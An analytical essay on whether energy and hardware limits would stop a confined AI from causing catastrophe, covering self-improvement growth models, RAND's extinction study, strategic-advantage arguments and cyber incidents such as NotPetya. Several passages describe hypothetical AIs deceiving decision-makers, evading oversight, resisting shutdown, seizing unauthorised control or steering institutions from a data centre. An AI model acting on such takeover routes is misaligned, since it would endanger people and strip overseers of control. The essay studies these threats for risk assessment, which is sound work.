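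In a remark on one of their theorems, they seem to make a stronger claim, that capability stays bounded whenever the limit on its growth rate has a finite maximum. This is false if "bounded" means that capability never passes some fixed level, because a constant cap on the rate still allows linear growth. An AI that can gain at most 5 units a year can still reach 100 in about 20 years and 1,000 in about 200. Perhaps they mean only that capability is finite up to any given date, but that's also true of exponential growth.

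Capability would have an upper limit if improvement stopped at some level, or if the total computing available over all future time were finite. A power limit guarantees neither, since a building limited to one gigawatt can use another gigawatt-year of energy every year. The paper also mentions controls that hold capability below a chosen level, but it does not include a design for them. Such controls would be relevant to preventing catastrophe if operators chose a level below the harm threshold, but operators would have to impose them deliberately because they do not follow from physical limits.

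There are problems with the measurements too. The paper's preferred scale records how far an AI's errors on a fixed set of tests have fallen towards the lowest achievable error. Nobody can score better than that, so the scale has a maximum of its own. An AI measured this way could never blow up, whatever its value of p, and the maximum would reflect the choice of tests rather than what the AI could do elsewhere. One version of the statistical test also starts by assuming that p is at most 1, and counts a failure to disprove this towards the certificate. Noisy data make such a failure more likely, so careless measurement would make an AI look safer. (Elsewhere the paper asks for an upper estimate of p that is no greater than 1, which is the right way round.)

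### Where the ceiling would have to be

Real growth would level off, and the simplest equation that does so is the logistic:

dI/dt = aI(1 − I/K)

Here K is the ceiling. While I is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As I approaches K the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. An AI that starts at 1 reaches a threshold H, if H is below K, after

t = (1/a) × ln[H(K − 1)/(K − H)]

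With the same threshold of 100 and the same initial pace, the crossing times are:

| Ceiling | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.32 years |
| 1,000 | 3.40 years |
| 200 | 3.82 years |
| 110 | About 5 years |
| 101 | 6.6 years |
| 50 | Never |

A ceiling ten times higher than the threshold delays the crossing by about four weeks. A ceiling 1% above the threshold only doubles the time to the crossing. Of the ceilings in the table, only the ceiling of 50 prevents it. A ceiling therefore helps only if it is near or below the threshold.

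The logistic curve is rather generous to growth, which it leaves almost unchanged until the ceiling is close. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) considers an AI for which research becomes harder from the start. The paper measures capability by the falling cost of a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale where today's AI is at 0 and the ceiling is at 1. For illustration, it places AGI (AI with broad competence across important tasks) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback from AI to research, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. At the initial pace, reaching 0.8 would have taken only 19 years, so the approach to a ceiling can cause a long delay in this model.

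Feedback can remove most of that delay. Burtsev describes it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

R = χa/σ

In this equation, a is the boost that greater capability gives to research productivity, χ is the share of that boost that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further research gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to a larger gain in the next round of development. As capability approaches the ceiling, σ grows without limit, so R always drops below 1 eventually.

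In a scenario with modest feedback, R falls below 1 well before AGI, but superintelligence still arrives after 25 years instead of 96. With the strongest feedback Burtsev considers, AGI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence follows about five months later. The ceiling is the same in every scenario, and all of them end in superintelligence because Burtsev placed superintelligence below that ceiling. He chose the strengths of feedback to show what could happen, not as forecasts, but the scenarios show that self-amplification can end long before growth does.

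### Reasons to expect growth to slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes one of the most careful cases against a long period of fast growth. He is willing to suppose that AI could approach human intelligence, and disputes only what defenders of the hypothesis expect to happen next. He first says that a claim this extreme needs unusually strong evidence, then gives four more specific reasons for doubt.

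One argument that growth will slow is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He says the problem lies in the pond, so it will affect AI researchers as well as human ones.

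He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers can't speed up a tenth of an algorithm, it will run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Resources and the laws of physics also limit progress, as when chips overheat or new factories cost billions. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear improvements. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

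These are good reasons to doubt that AI will accelerate through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad argues against people who expect machines to exceed us by as much as we exceed mice, and he grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. That might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the chess example, even linear improvement took computers past every human player.

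Thorstad also recalls a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expects a plateau of around 11 billion. He calls the overall effect fairly modest. But there were 4 billion people in 1975, and anyone then planning food supplies for 8 billion would have been right.

François Chollet makes a related argument about bottlenecks. He says a brain is one part of a larger system that includes tools, other people and culture, so when one part improves, the others soon hold it back. He thinks science already improves itself but still progresses linearly, with physicists achieving about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

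Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck, because people find ways around them. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed everything people knew about the game of Go after playing against itself for three days. He accepts that growth must end when matter and usable energy run out, but calls it a fallacy to conclude that a bounded process is harmless. His example is a supernova, which has a finite temperature but would still kill someone wearing a protective suit.

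Yudkowsky is right about the fallacy, which skips the same step as inferring C < H from C < ∞. His examples are weaker evidence about speed. The world economy grew by adding workers, land and energy, which an AI confined to one building can't do. AlphaGo Zero learned everything it needed from games it played against itself, but an AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

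The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which implies that about 2% of the work wouldn't speed up at all. In Thorstad's example, one-tenth of the work doesn't speed up, which limits the overall speedup to a factor of ten. Even that would shorten the crossing time in the worked example from 3.32 years to four months.

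*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how much clever thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, using data on hiring and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, researchers and computing are probably good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful thinking can largely replace scarce computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computing holds research back.

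Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 annual observations. They then tried a second version of their model, which assumes that larger AI models need larger experiments. It replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra experiments.

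We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of these companies, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is one of the quantities the second version deals with. They say the second version's estimate could be badly wrong.

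If the pessimistic version is right anyway, then by their equations a fixed supply of experiments would limit research effort, which rules out an intelligence explosion unless ideas get easier to find as AI advances. But steady research effort would still produce discoveries. Algorithms would keep improving at a falling percentage rate, as in the lower rows of the first table, and the equations set no level at which the improvement would stop.

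### Measuring the feedback

By 2026 there was enough AI-assisted research to attempt a direct calculation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
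- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates. They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5. For progress to accelerate, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

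They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the real figure may be lower.

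This is reassuring about the recent past, but the figure appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI increased the share of its research computing used to run AI coders 100-fold in six months. They also cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, AI models still failed most of the complex debugging problems in recent tests.

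*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a less settled result. Tadepalli distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Both have to improve quickly. If AI does more with each chip but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, it spreads the same computing power over more work.

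For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates a return that has to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew values at random from the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast it is. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion it predicts.

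In Tadepalli's model, an explosion means finite-time blow-up, so the other 51% is not the chance of safety. When the returns fall short, growth becomes slower than exponential, but the level of technology still rises with the total research done so far and has no ceiling in the model.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, provides evidence about what holds AI back today. Nearly all of the papers study systems that improve against a fixed external standard, such as a set of software tests, and very few study systems that can change their own standard of success. Self-improvement works best where something reliable can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where nothing can. Models that try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback sometimes make it worse. People still choose most research directions.

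The survey covers published work, and AI companies may have better unpublished systems. Still, it suggests that self-improvement will be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check than in AI's broader abilities. An AI could then become able to cause a catastrophe that depends mainly on software long before it was any good at managing people or laboratories.

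### Growth inside the data centre

With one gigawatt and a fixed set of chips, the AI has to train new versions of itself, run experiments and think on the same hardware. This makes the bottlenecks more serious for it than for a company that can keep buying chips.

Burtsev separates what software could do from what the available hardware can run. In his illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, even after allowing for better algorithms. In the scenario with modest feedback, a developer that has eight times the computing needed for AGI, and whose computing grows by about a quarter each year, never runs short. A building with fixed hardware would run short unless it started with 100 times the computing needed for AGI or found software savings beyond those Burtsev already counts. The factor of 100 is only an assumption, but a hardware limit of this kind could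 stop the AI at a definite level.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way growth could level off. Many improvements in algorithms seem to help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version of this, capability depends on whichever is smaller, the quality of the algorithms or the computing available for training. Once computing is the limit, better algorithms stop helping, and capability levels off however much research the AI does. Nobody has shown that the real relationship is so strict, or how capable the AI would become before levelling off.

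Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the 13 orders of magnitude in software might improve an AI. Every tenfold increase in effective compute has come with a rise of about 15 points on the Epoch index. If that continued, which is a very long extrapolation, 13 orders of magnitude would add about 195 points, or twelve times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Thorstad is right that this is far less impressive than a factor of ten trillion, but it would still leave the AI a lot of room to improve without more chips.

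### What slower growth is worth

The first table shows how much time people might have to respond to a dangerous AI. If they first realise something is wrong when capability reaches 10, they have 24 days until it reaches 100 with p = 2, 20 months with exponential growth, and ten years with p = 1/2. Twenty-four days is hardly enough time to bring the right officials together. A ceiling of 110 would double the 20 months to about 40. Cunningham and colleagues expect regulators, courts and democratic procedures to fall behind if AI accelerates, and warn that sudden jumps would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

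Noticing when an AI has begun to amplify its own progress may be harder than these figures suggest. Burtsev finds that the early stage looks much like ordinary improvement, and that heavy spending can produce fast progress without any amplification. Watching benchmark scores is therefore not enough. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and say there are no public data on AI labour.

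Time helps defenders most when the ceiling is only a little above the threshold, because they can then try to raise the threshold above the ceiling. With a ceiling of 110, they would have about five years to make a catastrophe 10% harder to cause, and if they succeeded, the AI would never be able to cause one. With a ceiling of 1,000, they would have to make it more than ten times harder, with less than three and a half years before the AI passed the original threshold.

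## Estimating what a catastrophe takes

The harm threshold of 100 in the growth tables was arbitrary, as was the scale. To cross a real threshold, an AI would need energy, materials, access to the right systems or people, knowledge, and enough time before somebody stops it. An AI that lacks one of these may be harmless even if it has plenty of the others, at least until it finds a plan that doesn't need the missing one.

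To put that more exactly, let n_i(p) be the amount of input i that a plan p needs, and r_i the amount the AI can get. The AI can cause the catastrophe if there is at least one plan for which

n_i(p) ≤ r_i for every input i.

A physical limit caps how much of one input, such as energy, a superintelligence can use. It prevents the catastrophe only if every plan that would otherwise work needs more of that input than the limit allows. For example, a limit on energy would not prevent the catastrophe if even one otherwise workable plan stayed within it.

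How much an AI would need to cause a catastrophe also depends on the rest of the world. Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that how much biological skill would make an AI dangerous depends on how good the world's biological defences are. So the threshold can fall while the AI stays the same, for example because a government connects more of its equipment to the internet.

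### Total control and catastrophe short of it

Much of the debate assumes that a dangerous AI is one that could take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a lower level, a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people, about one in 800 of those alive.

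An AI could have a major advantage and still lose, but its attack could kill people anyway. Suppose it attacked the power grids of several countries and cut off its own electricity in the process. People would die in the blackouts even though the AI gained no control. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may also have to be safe from every later attack.

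Sotala argues that competition could lead an AI to act before it was sure of winning. If two AIs could each take over given enough time to prepare, each has a reason to move before the other does, even at poor odds. An AI might also want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger rivals. This is speculative, since it assumes AIs with goals of that kind, but it gives a reason to doubt that an AI must be strong enough to win outright before anything bad can happen.

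Sotala also argues that an AI could be dangerous with only certain *crucial capabilities*, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, even if it weren't superintelligent in every respect. He admits that he has no complete list, and he gives no figures for how much of each capability would be enough. In his clearest example, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

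### Mass death, and loss of control

In the nuclear example, the scarce input is access to the weapons. Governments have already supplied the energy, materials and knowledge, and they work to restrict who can order the weapons' use. For an engineered pandemic, the scarce inputs include knowledge and laboratory work done by hand or by robot. More computing could ease the shortage of knowledge, but it would not do the laboratory work. Electricity for computing isn't the main obstacle in either case.

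Permanent loss of control depends on access in a broader sense, which includes authority and trust. An AI might seize these, or people might hand them over. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments let AI systems make more and more of their decisions because it benefits them, until they can't function without the systems. In another, a confined AI officially only advises a corporation but is in charge in practice, because its advice has always been right and nobody will risk their job by ignoring it.

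According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. These are all matters of skill or access. The skills may take a lot of computing, so energy still matters, but no one can tell from energy use alone whether an AI has reached that threshold.

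Nobody can state the threshold with much confidence in other terms either. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

A catastrophe is much harder to cause if it has to be permanent. Bostrom classes even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as an endurable disaster, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. To make its control permanent, an AI would have to survive every later attempt to remove it. It would need electricity and spare parts the whole time, but this physical need might not stop it, because people would keep supplying both for their own reasons if the economy depended on the AI.

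### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to bring about directly, and few people have tried to estimate what it would take. One attempt is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy.

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about AI doom. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario in nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill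 everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They counted only extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could make AI part of its decision-making, an AI could deceive the decision-makers, or an AI could gain unauthorised control. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would send up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

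Extinction by nuclear war is one case where the argument from physical limits works. The stock of warheads is finite, and RAND compared it with an estimate of what extinction would take and found it too small. But the same stock is far more than enough to cause mass death, and Vermeer himself calls the result of such a war cataclysmic.

The team was less sure about pathogens. A few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. To leave only 4,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in two million. Vermeer and his colleagues thought the lethality itself was probably achievable. The main obstacle was that isolated communities would shut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach them after the infrastructure it ran on had probably failed. The team could not determine whether this was a likely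 route to extinction, and could not rule it out.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

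They concluded that an AI would need all of the following to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer says causing extinction would be immensely challenging and could not happen by accident. He doesn't call it impossible, and he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the gases, better pandemic surveillance and AI safety research.

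The three scenarios are a small sample of what an advanced AI might try, so failing to find an easy route among them is only moderate evidence that there isn't one. The team also treated the scenarios mostly one at a time. They acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, making each part easier, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Even so, others have reached similar overall judgments. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* also says that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and it stresses the deep uncertainty. An essay in Noema goes further and calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because of the many physical constraints the AI would have to overcome first.

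RAND set aside every outcome short of extinction at the start, so its findings are not evidence that AI is safe from those outcomes. They include catastrophes as severe as a nuclear war that kills half of humanity.

### Does an AI in control need to hurry?

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, argues in a critical reply that RAND studied the wrong task. People who seize power usually show enough force to end resistance, and seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing about 1,150 of its nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

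The hardest obstacles RAND identifies come from the need for haste and secrecy. An attacker has to reach the last survivors before its own power supply fails, or make huge quantities of gas without anyone noticing. An AI that governed the world would not need to hide, and it could build whatever it needed to replace human workers before it harmed anyone. Causing extinction is therefore no harder than the easier of two tasks: killing everyone directly, or gaining permanent control and then using it to kill everyone. RAND mostly estimated the difficulty of the direct attack.

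It doesn't follow that control is the easier task. The Observatory asserts this without showing it, and Rotterdam is weak evidence. The German army had already invaded, and its bombers could have gone on to the next city. Germany needed to kill few people because the force behind its threat was so large, and an AI in a building has no such force. Germany's control also wasn't permanent, since the occupation ended after five years.

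The Observatory also says that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, so a study of three known methods can't show much. This is a fair criticism of confident reassurance, but taken too far, it would make every estimate of a threshold worthless, including the Observatory's own claim that the bar for control is much lower. The Observatory concedes that its scenarios are speculative. The best reading is probably that RAND's result holds for an AI that attacks while people still run the world, and that the Observatory's reply shifts the argument to whether an AI could take over in the first place.

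### Harm that costs its initiator little

A match can start a forest fire because the energy is already in the trees. *Leverage* is the ratio of the harm done to the resources the initiator uses. When leverage is high, limiting the initiator's resources does little to limit the harm.

Some harm has leverage because it spreads by itself. Suppose that a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) doubles the number of infected computers in every interval d. Starting from one computer, it reaches N computers after

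t = d × log₂ N.

A worm that starts on one computer reaches 8.5 million after about 23 doublings, and a hundred times as many after fewer than seven more. Whoever starts the worm pays only for the first copy, since the infected machines make the rest using their owners' electricity. Real worms slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, so the formula describes only the early stage.

Other kinds of harm take little energy to start because they draw on energy and equipment that people have already put in place. The world's power grids carry about 3,500 times as much power as the one-gigawatt data centre uses, and an instruction to open a circuit breaker takes almost no energy. Whoever launches a nuclear weapon supplies practically none of the energy it releases. RAND has also warned that there may one day be millions of robots that a software update could put under a hostile AI's control.

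By contrast, if the harm comes from something that has to be manufactured, producing a hundred times as much takes about a hundred times the energy and materials. RAND's climate scenario is an example. If "a few hundred megatons" means 300, and each kilogram takes 50 megajoules to make (a rough guess based on ordinary plastics), the total is 1.5 × 10^19 joules, or about 475 years of the data centre's energy use.

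An AI could try to get round this by using other people's factories. Vermeer notes that the world produces a greater mass of plastic every year, so the industrial capacity needed isn't far-fetched. But the AI would have to direct a large part of the chemical industry for years and keep the purpose from workers, suppliers and the scientists who monitor the atmosphere. Physical limits are most useful here because they make a plan slow and hard to hide, even where they don't make it impossible.

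High leverage may make the harm difficult for the initiator to aim. An AI that wanted to rule would have to avoid wrecking the power stations and chip factories it needed, but an AI indifferent to the consequences, or a person using one, would not.

### What a few people and one bad file have done

Digital incidents give the best-documented examples of leverage. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected up to 10,000 computers an hour, disrupted FedEx and Britain's National Health Service, and cost about $4 billion, according to Columbia SIPA (2022). It relied on EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked.

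A month later, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which used the same tool. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), the attackers compromised a program that the Ukrainian government required companies to use for tax reporting, and the malware then spread through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of global firms. It interrupted banking, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine, according to EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, and it halted a port in Mumbai. Fortune (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk said it spent up to 300 million dollars replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers.

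The United States charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, prosecutors allege that four of them developed parts of NotPetya, and describe a Pennsylvania hospital network that lost its most important computer systems for about a week.

The largest disruption of recent years was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update "as part of regular operations" (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). It affected computers that were online and received it in the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The update crashed 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*,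 2024), but they included the computers of airlines, banks and hospitals. Gorelick (2024) reports an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that US Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion.

| Event | What the initiator supplied | What other people had already supplied | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | A self-copying program | A leaked attack tool and millions of unpatched computers | About $4 billion |
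| NotPetya, 2017 | A self-copying program, with at least four alleged developers | The same tool, compulsory tax software and companies' internal networks | About $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One faulty update, sent by mistake | Security software with deep access to customers' computers | About $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone |

There is no public figure for what NotPetya cost to make. Even if it cost 100 million dollars, which would be a lavish budget for such a team, the usual damage estimate of 10 billion dollars is a hundred times larger. That estimate may be too low. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that effects on the affected companies' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and MLex reports that the research put those customers' lost profits at 15 billion dollars.

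NotPetya also shows that such an attack can do most of its damage outside the country it targets. Ukraine was the target, but an article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative puts its losses at 560 million dollars at most, or about 6% of the usual estimate of total losses.

The middle column of the table matters as much as the one before it. CrowdStrike could crash millions of computers with one file because it had spent years earning its customers' trust, and they had given it access to their systems. An outsider would have had to steal that access. An estimate that counted only the work of making the file would greatly understate what it took to cause the harm.

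None of these events came close to ending civilisation. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that about 99% of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July. Economists at Liberty Street found that the customers hurt by NotPetya borrowed from their banks and did not cut jobs or investment. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts the total losses from 21 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998 at no more than $310.4 billion, adjusted for inflation. That is less than half of the $635.8 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone, according to Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026).

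One reason is that people can often reverse digital damage. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts it with the damage from Hurricane Ida, which required physical repairs in tens of thousands of separate places, many of them hard to reach. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and found that those caused by cyberattacks had been less severe and easier to fix than people feared. He concludes that the familiar story in which a cyberattack leads to a blackout and then to social chaos "lacks historical support".

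Examples like NotPetya show that a small input can cause large damage, but not that the damage can grow without limit. It would therefore be a mistake to infer extinction, or even mass death, from them. Killing ten million people differs in kind from disrupting a company's computers for a week, and no incident in the table is a small-scale version of mass killing.

The record is not a guarantee either, because all of it comes from accidents or human attackers. Recovery from NotPetya also depended partly on what the malware happened to miss. Liberty Street's economists warn that NotPetya could have been much worse if it had hit the banks that lent to its victims. Maersk could restore its networks because a blackout in Ghana had happened to take one office offline. An attacker that targeted the means of repair might do more lasting damage, but it would have to find and reach them all.

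### What one gigawatt leaves open

At 100 watts per brain-equivalent, the four alleged developers of NotPetya correspond to 400 watts, or 0.00004% of the data centre's supply. Even a thousand times that, to allow for planners, spies and inefficient software, would leave more than 99.9% of the power unused. An attack of that size therefore needs very little energy, though this doesn't show that the AI would have the developers' skill. The conclusion would change only if brains did so much computing that a gigawatt could run one mind or none, as in the last rows of the earlier table.

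So the energy budget doesn't exclude large-scale digital destruction. It doesn't exclude mass death either, because the routes to it that take the least energy use weapons and systems that other people have built and powered. Those routes depend on access. The AI in the example starts with none, apart from its ability to exchange messages with people outside. How much access it could gain from those messages through superior planning is a separate question.

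One gigawatt is also enough power for a permanent loss of control. The AI could stay in its building, like Sotala's corporate adviser, and use no more power than before while people acted on its advice. Its influence would depend on how many institutions followed that advice and whether they could still stop following it.

The data centre's limits matter most for direct extinction. The AI has no factories, laboratories or robots, and its electricity supply would be far too small for the climate scenario. It would have to get people to do the physical work without noticing its purpose, and unless it could run without human maintainers, it would lose its electricity as they died. If it first gained lasting control over people and industry, it would no longer be limited to one gigawatt.

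## Judging how far skill makes up for scarce resources

The AI in the data centre has plenty of computing power but access to almost nothing else. To cause mass death or permanently take control away from people, it would have to make up for its lack of other resources by out-thinking them. How well this could work depends on how much extra skill its computing power gives it and how much that skill lets it achieve in the world, and both may show steeply diminishing returns.

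### Naam's argument from hard problems

Naam's main example is chemistry. Chemists have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then. The simulations are still difficult because the computation they need grows much faster than the molecule. Even with the fastest and crudest methods, doubling the molecule's size quadruples the computation. For some other problems, each extra unit of size doubles the computation.

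By the earlier estimate, the data centre can do about ten million times as much computing as one brain. What that buys depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem, N:

| Work needed | Largest problem with ten million times the computing |
|---|---|
| N | 10 million times larger |
| N² | About 3,200 times larger |
| N³ | About 215 times larger |
| 2^N | About 23 units larger |

If one brain's worth of computing could solve a 30-part problem of the last kind, the whole data centre could solve a 53-part one.

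Naam suspects that designing a better mind is a problem of this general sort. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The square root of 2 is 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.) Gwern points out that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself to get a successor just as intelligent. The same rule would also have stopped the makers, with an intelligence of 1, from building anything better than themselves. The rule can be made consistent with their success by letting a mind of intelligence I build one of intelligence 2√I. The successive AIs then have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approach 4.

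Naam may well be right that returns diminish. To get from there to the conclusion that AI won't change much, though, the argument needs several more steps, and Gwern fills them in roughly like this:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent has to do are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger tasks than its rivals.
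4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So one AI makes little difference, even if it is the best agent there is.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

He accepts that the conclusion follows, and attacks the premises.

### How well the replies hold up

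Proofs that a task is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is a textbook example. Yet by 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A gap that small doesn't matter to a delivery company. People can also change a task to make it easier, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

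This reply is strong in almost every case, because very few plans need a perfect answer. Cryptography is the main exception, because its designers look for problems whose typical cases are hard, and a key that is nearly right does not work. Gwern notes that spies mostly avoid having to break the encryption by stealing keys or tampering with computers in the post, but this requires access that the AI in the data centre lacks.

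His reply to the third premise is that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as how fast a particular machine runs. Two agents can face the same law of diminishing returns while one works thousands of times faster. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that robots wouldn't need to solve the hardest problems efficiently to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. The reply works well for problems in the upper rows of the table but poorly for those in the last row, where a thousandfold speed advantage adds only ten units.

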